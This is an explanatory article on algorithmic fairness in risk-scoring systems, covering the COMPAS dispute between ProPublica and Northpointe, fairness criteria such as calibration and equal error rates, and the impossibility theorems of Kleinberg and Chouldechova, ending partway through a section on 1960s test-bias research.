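# Fairness impossibility results, proxy targets and the neutrality of scoring systems

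## How a scoring system works, and the dispute over COMPAS

A scoring system estimates how likely a person is to have some trait that its users cannot observe directly, and the users base a decision on the estimate. Banks score loan applicants on whether they will repay, hospitals score patients on whether they will need extra care, and American courts score defendants on whether they will commit another crime. Algorithmic fairness is the study of when such systems treat people fairly, and in particular whether they treat one group as well as another. It draws on computer science, law and philosophy.

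The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the field's present shape to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use to score defendants. Journalists at ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, found the tool biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, examined the same defendants and found no bias. Both did the arithmetic correctly but reached different conclusions because they divided by different totals.

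### From records to a decision

Designers start with records about people whose outcomes they already know. They choose a target variable, the recorded outcome that the system will predict, such as rearrest within two years. They also choose the features, the facts about each person that the system may use, such as age or the number of earlier convictions. A statistical procedure then finds which combinations of features went with the outcome in those records. For each new person, the system uses these features to calculate a score, an estimate from 0 to 1 of the probability that the person will have that outcome.

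The procedure can use only people's features, so it cannot distinguish between people whose features are identical, even though some of them have the trait and others do not. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) bases its model of scoring on this point. A score of 0.8 therefore describes a group of people. If 100 people score 0.8, about 80 of them should have the trait, but the score cannot be used to identify which 80.

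People decide what follows from a score. They set a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags a person, and choose what a flag leads to, such as a refused loan, a place in a care program or a stay in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that the score is often one input among several for a judge or a doctor, who can ignore it.

### The error table

Once the outcomes are known, each person falls into one of four categories. Flagged people either have the trait (true positives) or lack it (false positives). Unflagged people either lack the trait (true negatives) or have it (false negatives).

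Two invented groups, A and B, have 1,000 people each, and a system scores each person either 0.8 or 0.2. In A, 500 people score 0.8, and 400 of them have the trait. The other 500 score 0.2, and 100 of them have it. In B, 200 people score 0.8, and 160 of them have the trait. The other 800 score 0.2, and 160 of them have it. The system flags everyone who scores 0.8.

| | A, flagged | A, not flagged | B, flagged | B, not flagged |
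|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 400 | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Lack the trait | 100 | 400 | 40 | 640 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 200 | 800 |

Four ratios summarize a table like this one. Each has a different denominator, and most of the confusion in the COMPAS dispute comes from forgetting which denominator a ratio uses.

| Ratio | Out of | Share who | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | everyone in the group | have the trait | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 320 of 1,000 = 32% |
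| False positive rate | people who lack the trait | get a flag | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 680 = 5.9% |
| False negative rate | people who have the trait | get no flag | 100 of 500 = 20% | 160 of 320 = 50% |
| Positive predictive value | people with a flag | have the trait | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |

The system mistakenly flags 100 people in A and 40 in B. The false positive rate is the number of mistaken flags divided by the number of people who lack the trait, and it is more than three times as high in A. Dividing the mistaken flags by the number of people flagged gives 20% in both groups, because the positive predictive value is 80% in both. These two measures are easy to confuse. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy wrongly defines the false positive rate as a share of the people whom the algorithm predicts to have the trait.

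So a flag is equally reliable in A and B, but a person who lacks the trait is much more likely to be flagged in A, and a person who has the trait is much more likely to go unflagged in B. These differences arise without anyone rigging the scores, and in both groups 80% of the people who score 0.8 have the trait, as do 20% of those who score 0.2.

### What COMPAS scores

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its makers, the statistician Tim Brennan and the corrections official Dave Wells, founded Northpointe in 1989. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the May 2016 article that opened the dispute, the company derived its scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. The questions cover topics such as a parent's time in jail, friends' drug use and fights at school. None is about race. Northpointe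 later disputed the number, writing in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items record a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. The company gave ProPublica the outline of its formula but kept the calculation itself private. Its guide for practitioners, which *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes, calls the approach "an objective method of estimating the likelihood of reoffending."

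In Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica did its study, each defendant awaiting trial received at least three scores, for recidivism (committing a new offense), violent recidivism and failure to appear in court. COMPAS reports each on a scale from 1 to 10 instead of as a probability. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low," 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high." *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that courts do not use the raw scores behind these numbers for decisions.

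Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, but courts elsewhere also used them in sentencing. ProPublica describes a Wisconsin case in which the prosecution and defense had agreed on a year in county jail for a man who stole a lawnmower and some tools. The judge saw the man's COMPAS scores, threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Brennan testified at the appeal that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS.

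### What ProPublica found and what Northpointe answered

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, the journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial and matched them, by name and date of birth, to court records running to April 1, 2016. In a check of 400 random cases, just under 4% were matched wrongly. The journalists counted a person as a reoffender after a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date. An arrest is only a stand-in for an offense. The error table covers 7,214 people and treats both "medium" and "high" scores, meaning 5 or above, as a flag.

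| | Black, flagged | Black, not flagged | White, flagged | White, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| Not rearrested | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |

COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not arrested again, a false positive rate of 44.9%. For white defendants the rate was 23.5%, or 349 of 1,488. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, at 47.7% compared with 28.0% for Black defendants. The score for violent crime showed the same pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. It was also a much weaker predictor, since only a fifth of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent offense.

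Northpointe replied with a 37-page report. Its central charge, according to the company's summary, *Response to ProPublica*, was that the journalists had chosen statistics that ignore the two groups' different base rates, which are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the table above. Northpointe looked instead at the flagged defendants. Of these, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants were rearrested, so a flag meant about the same thing for both groups. Northpointe called this property predictive parity. In a passage that ProPublica later quoted, the company described the gap in error rates as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently.

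In the example of groups A and B, Northpointe's comparison corresponds to the 80% against 80%, and ProPublica's to the 20% against 5.9%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that "both were right." A judge wants to know how often flagged defendants reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman made much the same point to ProPublica, that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's side and biased from the defendant's. Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no imperfect tool can satisfy both sides when base rates differ, so Northpointe could not have removed the bias from the defendant's side while keeping the score unbiased from the sentencer's.

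ProPublica also mixed up its denominators in its reply to the company. It described the 45% as the share of Black "higher risk defendants" whom the tool had misclassified, against 23% of white ones, but those are shares of the people who were not rearrested. Among defendants the tool flagged, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants were not rearrested, so the gap on the denominator ProPublica named is small and in the opposite direction.

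### Objections to ProPublica's method

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* gave two answers to Northpointe's complaint about base rates. One was a regression, a statistical model that holds several factors fixed at once. Among defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later rearrest status, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. In the invented example, members of A also get more flags than members of B with the same outcome, although the scores mean the same in both groups. The regression largely measures the gap in error rates again, with more controls, and doesn't settle whether that gap amounts to bias.

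The other answer was a mistake. ProPublica had calculated likelihood ratios, which measure how much a flag raises the odds of rearrest. A flag multiplied the odds by 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, so ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But the odds being multiplied depend on the base rate, which was higher for Black defendants. The calculation again gives rearrest rates of 63% for flagged Black defendants and 59% for flagged white defendants, the reverse of ProPublica's conclusion.

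Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, made a longer list of objections in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, published in September 2016. They said they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing. They worried that a poor study would turn policymakers against risk scores in general, even though unaided human judgment predicts worse and may be more biased.

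Flores and colleagues argued that defendants awaiting trial were the wrong population to test, because Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole. That is a fair warning about applying the results to other uses, but it is at least as much a criticism of Broward County, which was giving the scores to those defendants. They also objected that ProPublica had reduced COMPAS's three risk bands to two by wrongly grouping "medium" with "high". When they counted only "high" scores as a flag, the false positive rates in their sample fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, while the false negative rates rose to 62% and 80%. ProPublica had run the same check and found false positive rates of 16% and 5%. The gap between the false positive rates shrinks in percentage points, but their ratio grows from about two to about three. Chouldechova found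 a gap across the whole range of thresholds.

Their main argument was that ProPublica had ignored the established standards for detecting bias in tests, which come from education and psychology. Under those standards a test is free of predictive bias if the same score goes with the same average outcome in each group. Flores and colleagues found that COMPAS passed, or nearly so:

| COMPAS band | Black defendants rearrested | White defendants rearrested |
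|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

The tool also ranked people about equally well in both groups. When one person who was rearrested was compared with one who was not, the rearrested person had the higher score about 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white defendants. Chouldechova, working from the same data, agreed that the scores were roughly calibrated. The error rates still differed, at 42% against 22% at the lower threshold in Flores and colleagues' own tables. Flores and colleagues argue for preferring one comparison over the other because test designers have long done so. Whether that reason is good enough is a question about fairness that cannot be settled with the Broward data.

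They were plainly right on one narrower point. ProPublica had reported that the score performed differently for Black and white defendants based on a result with a p-value of 0.0578. That misses the usual cut-off of 0.05, which is already lenient for a sample of more than 10,000.

The most serious flaw went unnoticed for three years. Barenstein (2019) found it in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* by plotting defendants by the date they were scored. Those scored after April 1, 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica rightly dropped the ones with no new arrest but kept the ones who had been arrested again, so the file contained 998 too many reoffenders. Removing them lowers the base rates of reoffending from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The positive predictive values fall from 63% to 55% and from 59% to 49%, respectively.

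Correcting the error does not change the false positive rates, which count only people without a new arrest. It barely changes the false negative rates, because the surplus reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The correction does change the figures that Northpointe had relied on. Its flags were less reliable than either side had thought, and the difference between the groups was six percentage points instead of four. As Barenstein notes, Northpointe had used the same file without spotting the problem, and so had Flores and colleagues. Many later studies, including Chouldechova's, also used the file, which is why base rates of 51% and 39% are still common in the literature on COMPAS.

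## Three ways to compare groups

ProPublica and Northpointe each took a ratio from the error table and required it to be the same in both groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria of this kind, and psychologists who studied educational tests were already using similar ones in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) reduce these criteria to three families, which differ in whom they compare. The first requires equal selection rates and compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other. The second requires equal error rates and compares only people with the same outcome. The third requires calibration within groups and compares only people with the same score. In probability terms, the three families condition on nothing, the true outcome and the score, respectively.

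The formulas below use four letters. G is a person's group, S is the person's score, Y is 1 if the person has the trait and 0 if not, and F is 1 if the system flags the person and 0 if not. The vertical bar means "among," so P(F = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that gets a flag. For the invented groups A and B, the criteria give these results:

| Criterion | Compared among | Quantity | Group A | Group B |
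|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | everyone | share with a flag | 50% | 20% |
| Equal error rates | people without the trait | share with a flag | 20% | 5.9% |
| | people with the trait | share without a flag | 20% | 50% |
| Balance | people without the trait | average score | 0.32 | 0.235 |
| | people with the trait | average score | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Calibration within groups | people who score 0.8 | share with the trait | 80% | 80% |
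| | people who score 0.2 | share with the trait | 20% | 20% |
| Equal positive predictive value | people with a flag | share with the trait | 80% | 80% |

The system meets the last two criteria and fails the others.

### Equal selection rates

A system has equal selection rates, also called demographic or statistical parity, if it flags the same share of each group:

P(F = 1 | G = A) = P(F = 1 | G = B)

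A looser version requires only that the lower rate be at least 80% of the higher one. Some researchers connect it to the "80 percent rule" that comes up in US law on policies with unequal effects. In the example the lower rate is 40% of the higher one, so the system fails this version too.

Suppose everyone who is flagged gets a place in a care program. Members of B can complain that their group gets 200 places while A, which is the same size, gets 500. The formula does not include Y, so the complaint holds whether or not the members of B need care. This comparison suits people who think every group has an equal claim to the places, or who distrust the records of who needs care.

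The main objection to requiring equal selection rates is that the requirement rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*). Suppose the trait is a disease and doctors have a perfect test, which flags the 500 sick people in A and the 320 in B. To equalize the selection rates, they would have to flag 180 healthy people in B, ignore 180 sick people in A, or do some of each.

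Equal selection rates also allow a decision maker to choose well in one group and badly in the other. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires the same share of applicants from two groups but picks them carefully in only one. The carelessly chosen employees perform worse, and their group acquires a bad record. The company may do this unintentionally, because it has less experience with that group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a deliberate version, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against it later. Opposing biases can also cancel out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that a model can favor a group on one feature, penalize it on another, and still select the right share overall.

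### Equal error rates and balance

Hardt and colleagues proposed to compare people with the same outcome instead. Their criterion, equalized odds, requires two equations:

P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(F = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

The first condition equalizes false positive rates, and the second equalizes false negative rates. A perfect predictor meets both conditions because it makes no errors in either group. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which covers only people with the desirable outcome. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group, but it sets no requirement for people who would default.

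When the first equation fails, the complaint comes from people without the trait. If a flag means jail, they are the defendants in A who will not reoffend. As Kleinberg and colleagues put it, such people have done nothing to warrant their group's higher scores. If a flag means care, people in B have the stronger complaint, since the system misses half of those who need care. Barocas and colleagues defend the criterion because it shows who is harmed by mistakes. They add that reporting error rates by group gives decision makers a reason to collect better data.

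Error rates depend on a threshold. Balance is the version for the scores themselves, and it requires that people with the same outcome get the same average score in each group. With E for the average, the equations are:

E(S | Y = 0, G = A) = E(S | Y = 0, G = B)

E(S | Y = 1, G = A) = E(S | Y = 1, G = B)

If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the average score of people without the trait is the false positive rate, and balance is the same as equal error rates. With other scores, two groups can satisfy balance and still have different error rates. Suppose that, among people without the trait, everyone in the first group scores 0.3, while half of those in the second group score 0.1 and half score 0.5. Both averages are 0.3, but a threshold of 0.4 flags none of these people in the first group and half of them in the second.

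The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example of the reverse, where error rates are equal but balance fails. Two groups have 50 people each, and 40 people in the first and 10 in the second have the trait. The system flags everyone with the trait, plus 2 of the 10 people without it in the first group and 8 of the 40 in the second, so both groups have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of zero. Among flagged people, 40 of 42 have the trait in the first group and 10 of 18 in the second, so their calibrated scores are about 0.95 and 0.56. Everyone else scores 0. People with the trait thus average 0.95 in one group and 0.56 in the other. A stricter condition called separation guarantees both equal error rates and balance. It requires the whole spread of scores, not only the average, to match across groups among people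 with the same outcome.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that a system can reach equal false positive rates in ways that help nobody. In one example, prosecutors begin to enforce minor drug laws, mostly against Black people who pose little risk of violence and are released before trial. Suppose that this adds 1,200 people to group A, all of whom lack the trait and score 0. The false positive rate in A falls from 100 of 500 to 100 of 1,700, or 5.9%, which is the rate in B. The same 100 people are still wrongly flagged, and the police have arrested 1,200 more people.

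Worse predictions can have the same effect. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending for the Broward County defendants and flagged everyone at 25% or above. They then merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger sets and gave everyone in a set its average score. This pulled scores toward the group's average, which left fewer people above the threshold. The false positive rates of Black and white defendants became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than chance. By that point, a Black defendant who reoffended outscored one who did not 57% of the time, down from 76%. The Black defendants this system would detain are, in the paper's words, "simply unlucky" rather than the riskiest.

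### Calibration within groups and equal positive predictive value

Calibration within groups requires that, for every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that in Broward County, fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A woman with a 7 can object that the score overstates her risk and that a judge who trusts it will treat her too harshly. A judge who knows about the gap has an incentive to read the same score differently for men and women. Kleinberg and colleagues want calibration to remove that incentive.

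A COMPAS score of 7 is not a probability, so strictly speaking COMPAS could meet only the first half of the formula, which requires that people with the same score have the trait equally often in each group. Barocas and colleagues call this sufficiency. It is only slightly weaker than calibration, since designers can make a score that meets it calibrated by relabeling each value with the share of people at that value who have the trait. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the weaker condition "calibration" and note that even a score that ranks everyone backward can meet it.

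Ordinary training often produces calibrated scores. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, and its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. They conclude that requiring calibration would change little about current practice. The exception is a system whose inputs do not reveal which group a person belongs to, such as COMPAS, whose scores do not take sex into account.

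Equal positive predictive value is the counterpart for flags, and it is what Northpointe called predictive parity:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = B)

Equal positive predictive value is a weaker requirement than calibration because it pools everyone above the threshold and leaves out everyone below it. Even so, calibration does not guarantee it. In the blog post's example, the scores are calibrated, but the positive predictive values are 95% and 56%. When scores are calibrated, a group's positive predictive value is the average score of its flagged members, so it depends on how far their scores are above the threshold. In A and B, the values match only because every flagged person scores exactly 0.8.

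A bank can keep its scores calibrated and still use them to deny loans to everyone in a group. Suppose that the trait is repaying a loan and that the bank lends to people who score at least 0.8. If it then ignores everything that distinguishes members of B, all 1,000 of them score 0.32. The score is calibrated, since 320 of them would repay, but none of them gets a loan. The bank now refuses the 200 people who used to score 0.8, of whom 160 would have repaid. If being flagged meant jail, the same averaging would favor B, since none of its members would go to jail while half of A still would.

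Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighborhoods. In their example, a bank scores applicants only by zip code. If Black and white applicants in the same zip code default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to reject creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with many defaults. A bank that wanted only profit would not do this on purpose, because it loses good customers. But a designer who leaves out useful features through inexperience can produce the same result.

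### Treating similar people similarly

All of these criteria compare averages or shares, so a system can meet them and still treat two nearly identical people very differently. Dwork and colleagues proposed a rule for pairs of people, now known as individual fairness. It starts from a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, from 0 for people who are alike for the task at hand to 1 for people who are completely different. If p(x) is the probability that the system flags person x, then for every pair

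|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two people are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of being flagged, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. The rule uses probabilities because a fixed threshold gives opposite decisions to people just above and just below it. Treating everyone identically always satisfies the rule, so Dwork and colleagues have the decision maker choose whichever system best serves the decision maker's own goals while satisfying the rule.

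Whether a system obeys this rule depends on how distance is measured. In the running example, the distance could be the difference in scores, which is 0.6 between people who score 0.8 and people who score 0.2. Flagging everyone who scores 0.8 and no one who scores 0.2 then breaks the rule, because their chances of being flagged differ by 1, more than the distance allows. Flagging them with probabilities of 80% and 20% satisfies it, and the selection rates become 50% in A and 32% in B. A theorem in the paper implies that this gap of 18 percentage points is the largest possible under the rule with this distance. But if the distance between the two scores is 1, the original threshold is individually fair, even with its gap of 30 points.

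Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization propose the distance and keep it open to public criticism. They admit that justifying the distance is one of the hardest parts of their approach. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, objects that the rule requires little more than consistency. An employer who wants cheap labor could count applicants as similar if they would accept the same low salary, and would satisfy the rule by treating them alike.

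### Leaving group membership out

A much older idea is to remove race or sex from the inputs, so that two people who differ only in group membership always get the same decision. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, and legal scholars call it anti-classification. It restricts a system's inputs, while the three families of criteria concern its outputs, and satisfying one doesn't guarantee satisfying the other. For example, a system could produce the scores in A and B without using group membership, and the error rates would still differ.

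Removing the group label from a model's inputs may not change its scores, because other inputs carry the same information. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, visiting Pinterest is only weakly correlated with being a woman, but a browsing history with many such clues can reveal a person's sex quite accurately. A model without the label can use these proxy features to make essentially the same predictions. When the remaining inputs do not reveal the group, removing the label does change the scores, but it can hurt the people it was supposed to protect, as with the COMPAS scores for women. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

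Meeting a group criterion, however, often requires using group membership. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) looked for the pretrial detention rules that best balance the crimes prevented against the burden of detention. They proved that among rules with equal selection rates, the best one sets a separate threshold for each group, and that the same holds for equal false positive rates. A court might then detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6, which a system that ignores race cannot do.

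## Why the criteria cannot all be met

In groups A and B the scores are calibrated and the flags are equally reliable, but the groups differ on every other criterion. A designer cannot fix these differences independently, because the base rate is 50% in A and 32% in B. When base rates differ, making some of the ratios equal makes others unequal. Two short proofs show why, one for flags and one for scores.

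### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova needs only the error table. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN people have the trait and (1 − p)N people lack it. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. The system catches everyone with the trait except the share it misses, so the number of true positives is

TP = (1 − FNR) × pN

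Among flagged people, a share PPV have the trait and a share 1 − PPV lack it. The number of false positives is therefore

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who lack the trait. Substituting for FP and canceling N gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds that a member of the group has the trait. In the running example, the identity gives back the rates from the error table:

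| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50/0.50 = 1 | 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Group B | 0.32/0.68 = 0.47 | 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 | 0.50 | 5.9% |

Suppose the designers find better features for B, so that the system misses only 20% of the people with the trait, as in A, and a flag is still right 80% of the time. The false positive rate in B is then 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.80, or 9.4%, less than half of A's 20%. Raising it to 20% with equally reliable flags would require catching 170% of the people in B who have the trait. The designers can match both of A's error rates only if flags in B are right 65% of the time instead of 80%.

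The identity holds at any threshold, so Northpointe could not have escaped the conflict by moving the COMPAS cut-off.

That conclusion has an exception. If every flag is correct, PPV is 1, the middle factor is zero, and the false positive rate is zero whatever the base rate. Imagine a test that flags half of the people with the trait and nobody else, which means 250 people in A and 160 in B. Its positive predictive value is 100% in both groups, its false positive rate is zero in both, and its false negative rate is 50% in both. It meets both criteria and still misses 410 people. (A test whose flags are always wrong can also meet both, with a positive predictive value of zero.)

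The unflagged people give this test away. In A, 250 of the 750 unflagged people have the trait, and in B only 160 of the 840 do. Being unflagged is correct 67% of the time in A and 81% of the time in B. This share is the negative predictive value, or NPV, and the same derivation with the roles reversed gives

FNR = (1 − p)/p × (1 − NPV)/NPV × (1 − FPR)

Suppose that both error rates and both predictive values are the same in two groups with different base rates. The first identity allows this only if there are no false positives, and the second only if there are no false negatives, so the system makes no mistakes. The only exception is a system that is wrong about everybody, and reversing its flags would make it perfect.

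### The theorem for scores

The criteria also conflict for the scores themselves, before a cutoff turns them into flags that treat 0.81 and 0.99 alike. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration within groups and two balance conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. One balance condition applies to people with the trait and the other to people without it.

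The proof begins with a group's total score. If n people in the group each score s, their scores add up to ns, and calibration requires ns of them to have the trait. Summed over every value of s, this means the group's total score equals m, the number of its members who have the trait. In A, 500 scores of 0.8 and 500 scores of 0.2 add up to 500. In B, 200 scores of 0.8 and 800 scores of 0.2 add up to 320.

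The total can also be split by outcome. Let x be the average score of the N − m people without the trait and y the average score of the m people with it. Then

(N − m)x + my = m

For A this is 500x + 500y = 500, and for B it is 680x + 320y = 320. Each equation describes a straight line on a graph of x against y. Solving for x makes them easier to compare:

A: x = 1 − y

B: x = 0.47 × (1 − y)

The multipliers, 1 and 0.47, are the odds from Chouldechova's identity.

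Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so the pair has to lie on both lines. For any y below 1, the first equation gives an x more than twice as large as the second does, so the lines meet only at y = 1 and x = 0. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so y = 1 means that everyone with the trait scores 1, and x = 0 means that everyone without it scores 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two lines would coincide, and any point on them would satisfy both equations.

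In the actual scores, people without the trait average x = 0.32 in A and 0.235 in B, and people with the trait average y = 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B. Suppose that better features raise the average for people with the trait in B to 0.68. The average for people without the trait in B must then fall to 0.15 to satisfy the equation for B. This closes the gap between the groups for people with the trait, but widens it from 0.085 to 0.17 for people without the trait.

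Scores can be calibrated and still meet one of the two balance conditions. If all 1,000 members of A receive a score of 0.5, the scores stay calibrated and people with the trait average 0.5 in both groups. However, the system no longer distinguishes between members of A, and the other balance condition fails because people without the trait average 0.5 in A and 0.235 in B.

Equal base rates make all three conditions possible but don't guarantee a useful score that meets them. Giving everyone the shared base rate as a score always meets them, but it doesn't distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a more informative solution exists exactly when there are two informative, calibrated ways of scoring, one that gives people with the trait an average score at least as high in the first group as in the second, and another that gives them an average at least as high in the second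 group as in the first. Mixing the two in the right proportion removes the difference between the groups. If people with identical features must all receive the same score, this mixing is not allowed, and deciding whether an informative solution exists is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

### Near misses, and what the theorem leaves open

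Real scores never meet such conditions exactly, so an escape might lie in meeting them approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues allow each condition to fail by a relative error of up to ε. They prove that either the base rates then differ by at most f(ε), or people with the trait average at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

As ε shrinks, f(ε) shrinks to zero, though more slowly. With an error of 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105. The base rates in A and B differ by 0.18, which is more than f(ε), so a score within 1% of meeting every condition would have to give people with the trait an average of at least 0.895 in both groups. In the running example, those averages are 0.68 and 0.50.

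The theorem applies no matter how the scores are produced. They may come from a simple formula, a large statistical model or a judge's estimate, and chance may play a part. The method may use group membership or ignore it. Kleinberg and colleagues even assume that the exact share of people with the trait is already known for every combination of features, so collecting records on more people cannot remove the conflict. New features could, but only if they made prediction perfect.

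The theorem also applies regardless of where the outcome data come from. If police are quicker to arrest members of one group, that group's recorded base rate rises, and the theorem applies to the recorded rates. Better records might show no difference between the groups, which would remove the conflict, or they might show a larger difference. The conflict can arise without discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's probability of being a carrier must have at least one of three defects: its estimates are too high or too low for one sex, its average estimate for non-carriers is higher for one sex than the other, or its average estimate for carriers is.

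### Equal selection rates against the rest

Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a reason that fits on one line. The people whom a system flags are the true positives and the false positives, so

selection rate = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR = FPR + p(1 − FNR − FPR)

If two groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (1 − FNR − FPR). If both groups had A's error rates of 20%, the system would flag 50% of A and 39% of B. The difference disappears only if 1 − FNR equals FPR, and then the system is no more likely to flag people with the trait than people without it.

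*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an example of such a system. A bank has 6,000 mortgage applicants with long careers, of whom 2,000 would repay on time, and 2,000 applicants with short careers, of whom 200 would. It preselects 1,800 from the first group and 600 from the second, so the selection rate is 30% in both. The error rates also match, because in each group the bank has picked 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, as a lottery would. Legal and professional frameworks often adopt equal selection rates because the criterion can be checked without knowing anyone's true outcome. Bargh and colleagues want institutions to compare the groups' base rates before enforcing this criterion, since otherwise they may be demanding unequal error rates unknowingly.

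The same reasoning applies to scores. A group's average score is the average of x and y, weighted by the group's base rate. If balance holds and the scores carry any information, groups with different base rates have different average scores.

The conflict is sharper with calibration, because calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. The averages must be 0.50 in A and 0.32 in B, and even a perfect predictor cannot make them equal. Selection rates can still be equal. Suppose the system keeps its calibrated scores but flags all 200 people in B who score 0.8 and only 200 of the 500 in A, chosen at random. Both groups then have a selection rate of 20% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 80%, but among the people not flagged, 42.5% have the trait in A and 20% in B. A group's selection rate, PPV and negative predictive value (NPV) together determine its base rate, so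 all three can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal.

All of this assumes that the trait has only two possible values. With three possible outcomes, a rule can select the same share of each group and also treat people with the same outcome equally. Suppose that 40% of borrowers in one group default, 20% pay late and 40% pay on time, while in the other group the shares are 20%, 60% and 20%. A bank that lends to none of the defaulters, half of the late payers and all of those who pay on time lends to 50% of each group, and its decisions still depend heavily on repayment.

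### The same conflicts in the 1970s

Psychologists had encountered most of these conflicts four decades before the COMPAS dispute. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by employers and by universities that take federal money, people soon asked whether hiring and admission tests discriminated illegally. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed, most of it published between 1966 and 1976.

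Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, gave the first formal definition. Under it, a test is biased against a group if its predictions are consistently too low for the group's members, and biased in their favor if the predictions are consistently too high. Cleary's employer, the Educational Testing Service, worked on the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), which American colleges use in admissions. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three integrated colleges. At two colleges in the East, the same line relating scores to grades fitted Black and white students. At the third, in the Southwest, the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so Cleary counted it as slightly biased in their favor. Her standard is related to calibration, and Flores and colleagues relied on standards derived from it when they defended COMPAS.

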